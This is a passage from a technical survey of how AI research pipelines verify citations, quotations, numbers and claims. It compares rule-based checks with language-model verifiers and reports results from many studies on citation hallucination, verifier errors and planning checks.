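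Many false alarms occur because the tools misread references in PDFs or the databases have gaps. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) adds that the writer may cite a preprint when the database lists the published version, or cite a work too new for the database to include. Matching on the title alone avoids some of these false alarms. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of references across large collections of papers, found a matching title for 95.1% of them, so even if every unmatched reference were real, the false alarm rate would be about 5%. However, matching only the title also lets through references with a real title but the wrong authors.

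*PaperClaw* avoids the problem by building the bibliography from scholarly databases before writing starts and letting the writer cite only what is in it. Research pipelines also cite news stories, company pages and government websites, which often have no record to match against.

### CiteAudit, which combines code and models

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a record checker that works in four steps:

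1. A model that can read images, Qwen3-VL, extracts the title, authors and other fields of each reference from the PDF.
2. Code looks for the reference among those the system has already verified. An embedding model has turned each reference into a list of numbers, and the code accepts the new one without further checks if its similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.92.
3. Otherwise, code runs a Google search and downloads the top results. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges whether any of them matches the reference.
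4. If none does, a crawler fetches records from sources such as Google Scholar and publishers' websites, and Gemini judges again. A reference that fails here counts as fake.

Gemini also decides which step comes next, although the order is fixed and ordinary code could do the same. The criterion for a match looks like a rule:

$$S_c = \prod_{k} \mathbb{I}\left(\text{Consistent}(m_k, \hat{m}_k)\right)$$

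Here $m_k$ is a field of the reference, such as its title or year, $\hat{m}_k$ is the same field in the record found, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if not. One inconsistent field makes the product 0. But a language model following written instructions decides whether the fields are consistent. The title of an academic work must match word for word, apart from differences such as capitals and punctuation. Initials can stand for first names, and the years can differ by up to two if a preprint later appeared in a journal. The formula also covers identifiers such as DOIs, but the published instructions do not give the model any identifier, so it is unclear how the model would notice an invented one.

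Shi and colleagues tested the system on references from real manuscripts. It missed 23 of 467 faulty references and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 real ones, about 5% each. Because real references far outnumbered faulty ones, a quarter of its flags were wrong. On the same references, the commercial tool from GPTZero, the company that analyzed the KPMG report, missed 28% of the faulty ones and flagged 47% of the real ones.

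A second test used 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes, which Shi and colleagues made by altering real ones. The system missed 72 fakes and flagged 136 real references. Shi and colleagues consider the results on the two sets strongly consistent, but GPT-5.2 flagged no real references in this second test and 48% of the real references in the manuscripts. Clean, generated test data can evidently hide a serious false alarm problem.

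In the memory step, a fake reference that differs from a stored one by a single word in the title may well score above 0.92, and the system would then accept it without a search. The system also checks only whether a work exists and whether its details are right, so it would accept the stroke trial as a source for any claim.

### Whether the quotation is on the page

A quotation rule searches the cited page for the quoted words. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) allow three kinds of match: an exact match, a match after removing differences in capitals, symbols and formatting, and a match for text with an ellipsis in the middle. They gave 14 models 222 questions and sections of four clinical guidelines, and told the models to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim.

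All 1,065 quotations from Claude Opus 5 passed the check, and 98.0% of its claims had at least one quotation. But a language-model judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. The judge agreed well with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.86). In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week. The quotation included a recommendation for low-dose aspirin but not when to start it. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%.

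When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the same guideline sections for further evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The missing support was therefore mostly in the text the model had read, but the quotations were too short or covered only part of the claim. Only nine of the 401 claims that fell short did so because they dropped a limit on which patients they covered, as in the stroke sentence. However, the questions could all be answered from the supplied text, which is easier than open web research.

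The stroke example could easily pass the quotation rule. If the research notes quote the source's statement that the drug "cut strokes from 5.0% to 4.0%", every quoted word appears in the source, but the age limit may be in the previous sentence, which the notes leave out.

Strict matching also rejects honest quotations. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, the share of excerpts that matched exactly ranged from 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for Mistral Small 4. Most mismatches were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases, although Mistral Small 4 fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts. Lawyers who start a quotation mid-sentence may capitalize the first letter in brackets, as in "[W]here", so *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) instructs its checker to leave such words out of the search.

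Looser matching reduces these false alarms but misses some altered quotations. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how new a paper's ideas are, accepts a quotation if a score based on overlapping words exceeds 0.6. If a twelve-word quotation has "over 45" where the source has "over 65", eleven of the twelve words still match.

A string search can catch errors that a language model misses. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations altered to point to the wrong page of the right case. GPT-5 caught only 55.5% of them. Of the citations it missed that contained a quotation, 92% pointed to a page where the quoted words did not appear.

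### Whether the number matches

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a number rule for statistical databases. The model puts each figure in a tag with the identifier of a database record, which contains the indicator, country, year, value and unit. Code then compares the displayed figure $\hat{v}$ with the recorded value $v^*$. Depending on the policy, it may require equality, or accept rounding or a different scale, such as thousands. It may also accept an approximate figure if the text includes a word like "about" and

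$$|\hat{v} - v^*| \le \max(\delta, \rho\,|v^*|)$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed margin and $\rho$ a proportional one. With margins of 0.1 and 2%, for example, "about 5.6%" would pass for a recorded value of 5.7%.

Whether a figure passes depends heavily on the policy. In a demonstration, a model gave the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024 as 5.69%. The database had 5.69201612823412, so the figure received a warning under the exact policy. A policy that rounds to whole numbers would approve 6%, which Solatorio uses at the start of the paper as an example of a model's error.

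In the stroke example, the source contains the figures 5.0%, 4.0%, 1,200 and 65. The rule flags the 20% because it is calculated from the first two figures and does not appear in the source. But a simple rule that looks for the number anywhere on the page would accept the false claim that "the drug cuts strokes by 5%". Solatorio leaves derived values such as ratios to future work and suggests having code recalculate them. The writer would then have to declare the calculation, here (5.0 − 4.0) / 5.0. Code that tried every combination of figures would also approve the number because 5.0 × 4.0 is 20, a calculation unrelated to the reduction in strokes.

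Rules for checking numbers work best when the pipeline produced the numbers itself. *ScientistOne* (2026), a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, requires the score in the paper to match the best score in its records. Ordinary web pages rarely provide such a clear record to check against. Solatorio's design also depends on the writer to tag each figure, since it doesn't check untagged ones.

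### What a pass guarantees

A rule guarantees only the comparison it makes. Solatorio proves this for numbers. The display software marks a figure only if it matches the record in its tag under the chosen policy, so the writer cannot forge the mark. These guarantees hold however unreliable the model is. But none of the six rules compares meanings, which is necessary to determine whether a source supports a claim.

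Onweller and colleagues checked each citation at three levels. The first is whether the link works, which can be tested without a language model. A language model judges the second, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and the third, whether the page supports the specific facts. Among the 11 commercial models, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of citations were on topic, but the source supported the facts in 39% to 77% of citations. GPT-5 Mini did worst on factual support and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, yet their links worked at nearly the same rate (99.3% and 98.7%).

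Between 2 and 150 tool calls, the share of citations supported by their sources fell by an average of 42 percentage points, but more than 92% of links worked at every setting. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models confuse facts when they have to combine too many pages. They don't report how many citations each percentage is based on, so single steps in the decline may be noise. With 150 calls, 99.2% of GPT-5.4's links worked, so a gate that tested only links would have passed nearly all of its citations, even though five in six failed the check against the source.

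## Checks made by language models

In a model-based check, a language model or a trained classifier compares the meaning of the claim with that of the source. In principle, it can therefore catch the missing age limit in the stroke sentence. Unlike a string match, however, it can reach the wrong verdict even when it compares the right two texts.

### From a paragraph to a verdict

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, publish the instructions for a typical check of this kind. Their pipeline answers questions about European heart guidelines and then checks its own answers. One model splits an answer into single-fact claims and tags each as a general medical statement or a statement about the patient. Claims about the patient skip the check because a guideline cannot confirm them. For every other claim,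 software retrieves the five guideline passages with the most similar embeddings. The model then receives the claim and those passages, with an instruction to use nothing else. It returns "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable", a one-sentence reason, and the identifier of the most relevant passage so a person can check the verdict.

If a claim has a citation, the verifier can check it against passages from the cited source alone. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) returns its first verdict if it is definite. Otherwise, in a second phase, it extracts passages, judges the claim against all of them together, and returns "not enough information" if the evidence is still inconclusive.

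Splitting a claim into parts can remove context needed to check them. Suppose a report states that "among patients over 65, the drug cut strokes by 20%, and it caused no more bleeding than a placebo". On its own, the second half no longer shows which drug or age group it refers to. To avoid this, the model in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) selects a sentence that can be checked, adds the missing context so that it stands alone, works out how its parts relate, and then splits it. The model can also stop early and report that the sentence contains no verifiable claim.

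*TriQua* (2026) tests claims after they have been split from the original text. A model reads each claim by itself, marks any words that refer to something outside it, such as "it" or "other conferences", and looks in the original text for what they mean. If the text has the answer, the claim fails because it should have included that information. This would catch the "it" in the bleeding claim. But once someone has filled in the drug's name, "the drug caused no more bleeding than a placebo" contains no such word, so the claim could pass without its age limit.

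*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by checking whole sentences in the context of the whole report. A sentence fails if any part of it lacks support, but the label doesn't show which part.

### A small classifier for the clear cases

Calling a large language model for every claim in a long report is expensive, so some verifiers use a cascade. The first step is an entailment classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a passage is to imply a claim, contradict it, or do neither (neutral). If one of these verdicts is probable enough, the check ends there. The language model judges only the remaining claims.

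DeepHalluBench works this way, with a threshold of 0.99. Zhan and colleagues tested the cascade on 659 claims from FEVER, a set of claims about facts in Wikipedia, and 279 scientific claims from SciFact-Open. The classifier settled about 40% of the claims in each set. The cascade was more accurate than the language model alone by only about five claims on FEVER and one on SciFact-Open, so its main benefit is that the language model has fewer claims to check.

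The classifier's confidence was less reliable on scientific claims. Of the claims it settled, it got four of 261 wrong on FEVER and eleven of 111 wrong on SciFact-Open. Those errors are final, because the language model never checks those claims.

A badly designed first step can do much worse. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), the software ignored the probability of neutral and compared only those of entailment and contradiction, so it gave a definite verdict on 978 of 1,025 claims with insufficient evidence. For one of these claims, the classifier gave neutral a probability of 97%, but the verdict was "support" because entailment was slightly more probable than contradiction. All three language models in the study judged that claim correctly.

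*InteGround* (2025) found that language models tend to accept a claim on incomplete evidence and fill the gap from their own knowledge, while entailment classifiers are more conservative. Adding the classifier's prediction to the language model's prompt made its judgments stricter but somewhat reduced overall performance. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) argues that two verifiers with the same accuracy can be worth combining in a cascade if they make different mistakes.

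### Scoring a whole stage against a rubric

A plan contains few factual claims to check, and research notes can be accurate but too thin. In these cases, a model can score the work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The verifier in *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* receives the plan along with the planner's reasoning, tool calls and results. It scores the work, reviews its strengths, weaknesses and possible improvements, and then accepts or rejects it. At the research stage, its criteria include search depth and whether the findings agree with the retrieved pages.

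Rubrics usually define their levels in words. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) rates an agent's sources as excellent if all key claims come from targeted, high-quality pages, and as poor if the agent often relied on vague or unsuitable ones. The levels "good" and "needs improvement" fall between these, and telling them apart takes judgment.

Answers that contain false claims can also score well. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and its controlling software on 230 financial questions. When a model judge scored the answers only against rubrics written for each question, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash running on software called Pi came first. It lost 7.58 points out of 100 and fell to fourth when the score also reflected a check of individual claims. In 41.7% of its answers, at least one claim had no support in the trace and conflicted with outside evidence. A gate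 that accepts work on a rubric score alone would have let many of those answers through.

### Verifiers that run their own searches

The checks described so far compare a claim with material that the pipeline already has. Some verifiers search for evidence themselves, which lets them check claims that have no citations and discover that a cited source is outdated or disputed. These verifiers assess whether a claim is true, rather than whether the cited source supports it.

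DeepFact-Eval, the verifier that Huang and colleagues built, takes a sentence from a report and reads the whole report for context. It then writes several search queries, retrieves documents through Google and summarizes them. Because a summary may leave out the detail that matters, it also searches each document for answers to follow-up questions. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it searches again. Otherwise it returns a verdict and a reason.

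Huang and colleagues compared it with other verifiers on 621 sentences from 15 research reports. All the verifiers in this table ran on GPT-4.1:

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, which judges from search snippets | 55.9% | 59.4% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a research agent used as a verifier | 69.1% | 1.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 11.0% | $0.21 |
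| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 11.8% | $1.16 |

SAFE often rejected a claim because its search had failed. GPT-Researcher almost never rejected a good claim, but a third of the claims it passed lacked support. DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose to 87.2% with GPT-5. At the GPT-4.1 price, checking a 400-claim report would cost $464 one claim at a time, or $84 in groups of ten.

*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar verifier made of five agents. The first extracts points to verify, such as dates, figures and causes. The second plans how to check each point and what type of source it needs, the third runs the searches, and the fourth changes the plan as results come in. The fifth reports "support", "refute" or "doubtful" for each point, with citations. StepFun, which built the system, used these agents to produce data for training a single model to verify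 as it worked. If that model is the same Step Deep Research system that often filled gaps in its evidence while drafting, the training does not seem to have been enough to prevent this.

### How well experts do

A verifier's measured accuracy depends on the labels researchers compare it with, and experts are poor at producing these labels. Huang and colleagues recruited specialists with PhD-level training, who each proposed research questions in a field where they had published. Research agents wrote reports on these questions, and the specialists each checked sentences from the three reports they felt most confident about. The correct answers were known for 143 of these sentences. The researchers had created 120 of the 143 by putting an error into a real sentence, for example by dropping a qualification or reversing cause and effect.

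Working alone, the specialists correctly judged 60.8% of the 143 sentences. Rejecting every sentence would have scored 84%, so they must have accepted many of the planted errors. They knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing.

In three further rounds, the specialists reviewed the verdicts and reasons of increasingly strong verifiers and revised their labels where the verifier had better evidence. Accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. *DeepFact* counts four rounds because it includes the first, in which the specialists had no help. The gain may be partly due to the specialists growing more suspicious, since they saw the same claims several times and most of the hidden ones were wrong.

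In the first of these reviews, the specialist had been wrong and the verifier right on 40 sentences, and the specialist switched to the right answer on 32 of them. The specialist had been right and the verifier wrong on another 23, and the specialist changed only four of those labels for the worse. None of the labels improved on the 16 sentences where both had been wrong. A human reviewer can therefore add a lot to a verifier that gives its reasons, but mainly where the two make different mistakes.

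### Why most flags can be wrong

A verifier's catch rate is the share of errors it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct claims it flags. The chance that a particular flag is right depends on both rates and on how common errors are among the claims checked.

Suppose a report has 400 claims, of which 40 are wrong. A verifier with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% flags 32 of the 40 errors. It also flags 36 of the 360 correct claims. That makes 68 flags, of which 47% are right. If *e* is the share of claims that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

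$$\frac{c\,e}{c\,e + f\,(1-e)}$$

A pass is much more reliable than a flag in this example. The verifier passes 332 claims, and only eight of them (2.4%) are wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate to 2% would leave about seven false alarms and make 82% of the flags right, while raising the catch rate to 100% would make only 53% of them right.

The invented rates are realistic. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 12% of supported claims, and its published results imply that it caught a little under 80% of unsupported ones. Most of its flags were right in that test because about two in five sentences were unsupported, many of them by design. In a report where one claim in ten is wrong, more than half of the same verifier's flags would be wrong.

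### Half the refutations in a cardiology audit

Masimov and colleagues checked by hand every claim that their verifier had refuted, whereas most evaluations treat the verifier's verdicts as correct. In their study, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, without seeing the guidelines. The cheaper GPT-4.1-mini then split the answers into claims and verified them in three separate runs, using four ways of retrieving the passages.

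The verifier refuted 606 claims, counting repeats. Of these, 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines, so the verifier was right to refute them. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the verifier was wrong to refute them. A further 50 were correct according to another source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. Limiting the search to the relevant section of the right guideline raised the share of correct refutations only slightly, to 51%.

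The pass verdicts were more reliable. A clinician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five errors. The sample deliberately included claims that a second model had disputed. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

The clinician also confirmed the real errors among the refuted claims, but apparently not the cases labeled as verifier errors, some of which may be open to dispute. The 235 wrong refutations concerned 75 distinct claims, and in 15 cases they led the pipeline's correction step to turn a correct claim into an incorrect one.

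Most of the 59 distinct real errors were small changes. Of these 59, 25 were wrong thresholds or doses, and 14 changed the strength of a recommendation, for example from "should be considered" to "is recommended". Six applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients, as the stroke sentence does. Models can therefore catch this kind of error, although one of the five errors the clinician found among the accepted claims also applied a rule to patients it did not cover.

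### Ungrounded does not mean false

People can also misread a verifier's correct verdict about the evidence, because a claim without factual grounding may still be true. *AgenticFinBench* separates grounding from truth in two steps. A model first looks for support in the complete trace, including tool results and calculations whose inputs appear there. The agent's own reasoning does not count as support. If the trace is insufficient or contradictory, the model then checks the claim against outside evidence. A claim counts as a hallucination only if the trace does not support it and outside evidence contradicts it.

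Between 43% and 91% of ungrounded claims were true, depending on the system, so treating them all as false would have been misleading. With GPT-6 Astra, 14.8% of all claims were true but ungrounded, and 0.9% of answers contained a hallucination. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi, the figures were 1.5% and 41.7%, so ranking the two by grounding alone would put DeepSeek ahead even though it hallucinated in far more answers.

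Agents can also misuse evidence they have found. One agent reported that the share price of the toy company Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, although the data it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

Experts labeled samples from both steps. The model's labels matched their final labels on 92% of the claims at each step, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. This is strong evidence that the distinction is workable.

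### Errors that leave nothing in the text

A verifier can compare a false dose with the source because the dose is on the page, but a missing age limit leaves nothing on the page to compare. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) encountered this difference in *One note in three*, a study of AI scribes, which write up a doctor's consultation with a patient. They collected 565 notes from three commercial products, and a language model proposed possible errors. Two models from different companies reviewed 5,898 of these, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements.

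This panel upheld 618 of the suspected errors. It upheld 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and measurements and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. The rate was even lower for two other categories, including plans written up as if they had already happened (4.5%). In these three categories, the reviewer has to judge what the note should have contained or how firmly it should have been worded.

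These shares do not prove that the panel overlooked real omissions, because many of the missing facts may have been unimportant. In ten of 40 rejected omissions that the researchers examined, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Among suspected errors that it rated highly important, the panel upheld omissions about as often as other errors. The share upheld also depended heavily on the instruction. In a sample of 1,295 suspected errors, one model upheld 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% when asked to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

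Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one planted error and measured how often a model judge scored the faulty note below the clean one. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, the judges did this 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered content, and 50% to 63% of the time for omissions. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes did not solve the problem. An earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite found that physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

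The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked whether the note contained each one. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. Another, which did everything in a single call, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions. A research pipeline could use the same method by listing the conditions attached to a result, such as an age limit, and checking that the claim keeps each one, though Fox and colleagues did not test research reports.

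### Wrong verdicts with the right evidence

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested whether more searching reduces the errors of a verifier that searches for evidence. They used 293 claims from FEVER, a harder version of FEVER, and AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. A small language model judged each claim from at most eight passages. In the first setup, it searched only a small store of evidence that human annotators had selected, so finding the right passage was easy.

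The verifier was wrong on 62 of the 228 claims that had evidence in the store. In 56 of those 62 cases, the model had all the evidence the annotators considered necessary. Software had dropped part of the evidence in two cases, and the other four were technical failures. More elaborate search procedures needed two to nine times as many model calls and gave no consistent gain.

Some of the wrong verdicts came from fixed rules that ran after the model. If the model's answer failed a rule, the software replaced its verdict with "not enough information". One claim was that Labor Day could not honor workers' contributions. The model correctly reasoned that the holiday does honor them, so the claim was false, but it wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A rule detected the contradiction but could only withdraw the verdict, not correct it. Another rule required an extra check whenever a claim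 reported what someone had said. It was wrongly applied to "35% of revenue goes to states" because "states" can be a verb. The rules changed 24 verdicts, of which ten had been right before the change and only five were right after it.

Judgment errors dominate with the easy store because of how it is designed. When the verifier had to search all of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. On the Wikipedia claims, nearly all of the loss involved claims that the evidence could not settle. The larger store contained pages on the same subject, and the model treated them as decisive. A gate that checks a citation is closer to the easy setup, since it already has the cited page. For such a gate, the results suggest that improving the judge would help more than adding searches, though the model in this study had only nine billion parameters and a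 stronger one might make fewer judgment errors.

### Whether the verifier should differ from the writer

If the same model writes a claim and checks it, an error learned in training could affect both steps. *InteGround* found that models tend to fill gaps in the evidence from memory, so the verifier may fill a gap with the same false fact that the writer used. Models are also known to prefer their own output when they act as judges.

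In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks on a computer's command line and check their own work. The agents almost always ran a check, but the checks detected only 61% of wrong solutions. When a check found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. The agents worked on programming and system tasks rather than research reports, and Luo and colleagues did not test whether a separate model would have caught more errors.

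Other evidence suggests that sharing a model matters less than one might expect. In the cardiology study, Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4, which had written the answers, judge the refuted claims again. Given the guideline passages, it rejected 234 of the 284 real errors (82%). *AgenticFinBench* tested for favoritism by replacing its DeepSeek judge with one from an unrelated family. The DeepSeek judge favored DeepSeek systems by 0.11 points out of 100, which is indistinguishable from zero. That test covered only rubric scores, so it could have missed favoritism in judging facts.

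Different models share many mistakes. GPT-5.4 also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had wrongly refuted, but only 11 of 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted. Requiring both models to reject a claim would have raised the share of correct flags from 47% to 61%, but would have let 50 more real errors through. The models may share mistakes because both come from OpenAI, but they also read the same five passages, and a misleading passage can mislead any model. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical evidence to ten models from eight families. At least seven of the ten declined to give a definite answer on 26 of the 215 claims that had one.

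Searching for evidence in a different way can help even when the model is the same. Huang and colleagues had three verifiers review one another, two of which ran on GPT-4.1 but gathered evidence differently. In every pairing, the results after review were more accurate than those of the reviewed verifier alone. None of these studies changed only the model and counted the errors that got through, so the value of using a separate model remains uncertain. There is better evidence for giving the verifier the original source, not just the writer's account of it.

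### Why rules usually run first

Rules and models differ in cost, repeatability, and what they can detect. A rule that matches a quotation or an address costs almost nothing per claim. The cost of model-based checks varies widely. In the cardiology study, answering a question and then checking and correcting the answer cost less than two cents per run, because a cheap model did most of the processing on short passages. DeepFact-Eval cost more than a dollar per claim.

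Unlike a rule, a language model may give different results for the same inputs. A rule's result changes only when its inputs do, such as when a website is down on the second attempt. Pavlíček and colleagues sent each of 293 requests to the same model twice, with settings chosen to remove randomness, and 20 verdicts changed. Single runs of the cardiology pipeline flagged 36% to 41% of the distinct errors that the audit confirmed, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Part of that variation may come from the answers, because the pipeline seems to have written new ones for each run.

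Only a model can judge whether a passage supports a claim. Running rule-based checks first saves this more expensive check for the cases that need it. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools for checking references, the first stage settled 882 of 1,119 references, and only the remaining 237 went to a model that could search. This also limited how many correct verdicts the model could overturn.

The order works only if the first stage is reliable on the cases it settles. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automatic check whose labels agreed with human ones on only 46% of a sample. A model with web search then re-examined the 31,980 citations that the check had flagged as fabricated or unverifiable, but not those the check had accepted as real. Skipping the accepted citations had worked on earlier data but failed on this set.

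## Checking the plan

Before the research starts, a verifier can compare the plan with the user's question. Suppose a user asks how well a stroke drug works in patients with diabetes and why Germany stopped paying for it. The verifier should check that the plan covers every condition in the question, such as the restriction to patients with diabetes. It should also check the question's premises, because the second part has no answer if Germany still pays for the drug. Each part should be possible to research, which may not be the case if Germany's reasons lie in a confidential price negotiation. The plan should also state what evidence would settle each part, such as a trial that reports strokes among diabetic patients separately.

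Coverage is the easiest of these to check because it requires only the question and the plan. It is also worth checking, since the systems that Zhan and colleagues tested ignored between 4% and 29% of users' restrictions. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 compares a plan with a list of criteria for the question and links each criterion to the parts of the plan that address it. Some criteria can't be judged from a plan but still count in the total, so even a perfect plan can score below 100%. According to the paper, the score measures coverage, not the quality or accuracy of the finished report. A working pipeline would also have to derive the criteria from the question, and it could miss one.

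Checking a premise takes at least one search, but designers disagree about whether a planner should search. PTAH's planner does, while the system in *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) writes and reviews its outline before any search, because early results can pull a plan toward whatever is easy to find. That review could not reveal that Germany still pays for the drug. The planner might catch the mistake later, when it compares the first findings with the outline and can change the remaining steps. A quick search before planning might also miss a false premise, because confirming that a question has no answer can take far longer, as it did for Zhan and colleagues.

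### PTAH's planning check

PTAH's planner runs a few searches on the topic, then writes a plan with an overview, goals for each section, the types of evidence it expects and the images the report should include. After the plan passes the format rules, a language model applies a rubric to the planner's whole trace. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* describes the rubric as covering whether the search strategy made sense and whether the outline is complete and agrees with the pages the planner found. A verifier given only the plan could not judge the search strategy or the outline's agreement with those pages.

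If the model rejects the plan, the planner revises it and can run more searches. The model's written review at least shows what to change, which a bare rejection would not.

Planning takes 192 seconds on average, out of 1,015 for a whole run. It takes 853 seconds when the verifier is DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, partly because the stricter verifier causes more rounds of revision. The paper does not report whether those revisions improved the plans. In the standard setup, the planner and the verifier both run on Qwen3-32B, so both could misread a question in the same way. Without a verifier, some runs fail at the planning stage because of unreadable output, repetition and incorrect tool calls, which is better evidence that the format rules help than that the rubric does.

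### A test for each subtask

A planner can also write the checks for later stages. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system for general tasks whose planner divides a task into subtasks and defines named inputs and outputs for each. The planner also writes tests for every subtask, either as Python code or as plain-language instructions for a model. In a research pipeline, a code test might check that the reduction in strokes is a number between 0 and 100, while a plain-language test might check that the trial has a placebo group.

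A cheaper model carries out each subtask without seeing the overall task. If its output fails any test, it receives the reason and tries again, up to three attempts in total. If the third attempt fails, the planner writes a new plan based on a record of the failure, and work restarts from the beginning.

Xu and colleagues compared VERIMAP with the same kind of multi-agent system without a verifier, and with one whose general-purpose verifier had only the subtask's instructions to judge by. GPT-4.1 was the planner and GPT-4o mini did the subtasks. The table gives the share of tasks solved:

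| Tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Planner's tests (VERIMAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across several news articles (MultiHopRAG) | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Harder programming (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Competition mathematics (Olympiads) | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

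MultiHopRAG is the closest of these to a research pipeline. Adding a general verifier raised accuracy on it by more than ten points, but the planner's tests added only 0.6 points (three questions out of 500). With other planners, the planner's tests did worse than the general verifier, by 10 points with o3 and 14 with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 alone, with no plan or verifier, answered 84.4% of the questions, more than any of the multi-agent systems. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model already does well on a task, a good plan can be harder to produce than the answer itself. That could explain why the single agent scored highest, but not why the general verifier beat the planner's tests.

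The type of test probably matters. VERIMAP ran an average of 14 code tests on each of the harder programming tasks. On MultiHopRAG, it ran about seven plain-language tests per question and only one code test for every four questions. Most research subtasks are like MultiHopRAG's news questions, where code can check the form of an answer but not whether it is right.

Nearly all of VERIMAP's wrong answers on MultiHopRAG seem to have passed their tests. It got 21.8% of the questions wrong, and Xu and colleagues report that wrong answers passed verification in 21.2% of cases, which appears to be a share of all questions. This is partly because work that fails a test gets another attempt. The planner's tests rejected correct work less often than the general verifier did (4.8% against 14.2%). But they can only check work against the planner's understanding of the task, so if the planner has overlooked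 the restriction to patients with diabetes, its tests won't check for it.

### Deciding in advance when research is finished

Agents often stop searching too early. In the system that Choubey and colleagues built at Salesforce, each research agent therefore starts by listing the criteria its search must meet, and keeps searching until it judges that it has met them. In one example, on population forecasts for people aged 65 and over in Japan, the agent must find their number and share of the population in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050, and the change over each decade. It must also consult three named statistical bodies, note any disagreement between them and attribute every figure to its source.

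The main test had ten scenarios in which the system prepared a salesperson for a meeting with a customer. A checklist of 124 questions measured how well each report covered what the salesperson needed to know, with a score of 1 to 5 per question. Choubey and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

| Version | Mean coverage score | Questions scoring 4 or 5 | Public searches |
|---|---|---|---|
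| Full system | 4.31 | 82.1% | 327 |
| Without completion criteria | 4.02 | 73.7% | 224 |
| Without review of the outline | 3.94 | 70.8% | 216 |
| Without an outline | 3.80 | 67.3% | 198 |

The rows seem to be cumulative, meaning the third version also lacks the completion criteria. Choubey and colleagues say that removing the criteria did the most damage, which fits the numbers only if the rows are cumulative. Reviewing the outline would then add about three percentage points to the share of well-answered questions, and the completion criteria about eight. With ten scenarios, three points could easily be noise.

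The version without criteria also ran about a third fewer searches. No version searched more without criteria, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from knowing what to look for. The scores measure coverage and usefulness, not whether the sources support the claims. More searching could make citations worse, as it did in the tests by Onweller and colleagues, though this may be less likely in the Salesforce system because each agent works with a smaller share of the material.

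This check is weaker than a gate with a separate verifier, because each agent sets its own criteria and decides when it has met them. *Explore Before Committing* has a separate step that combines the results of several lines of research and checks each candidate answer against every condition in the question. This step returns either a final answer or a request for more searching that lists the unresolved conditions.

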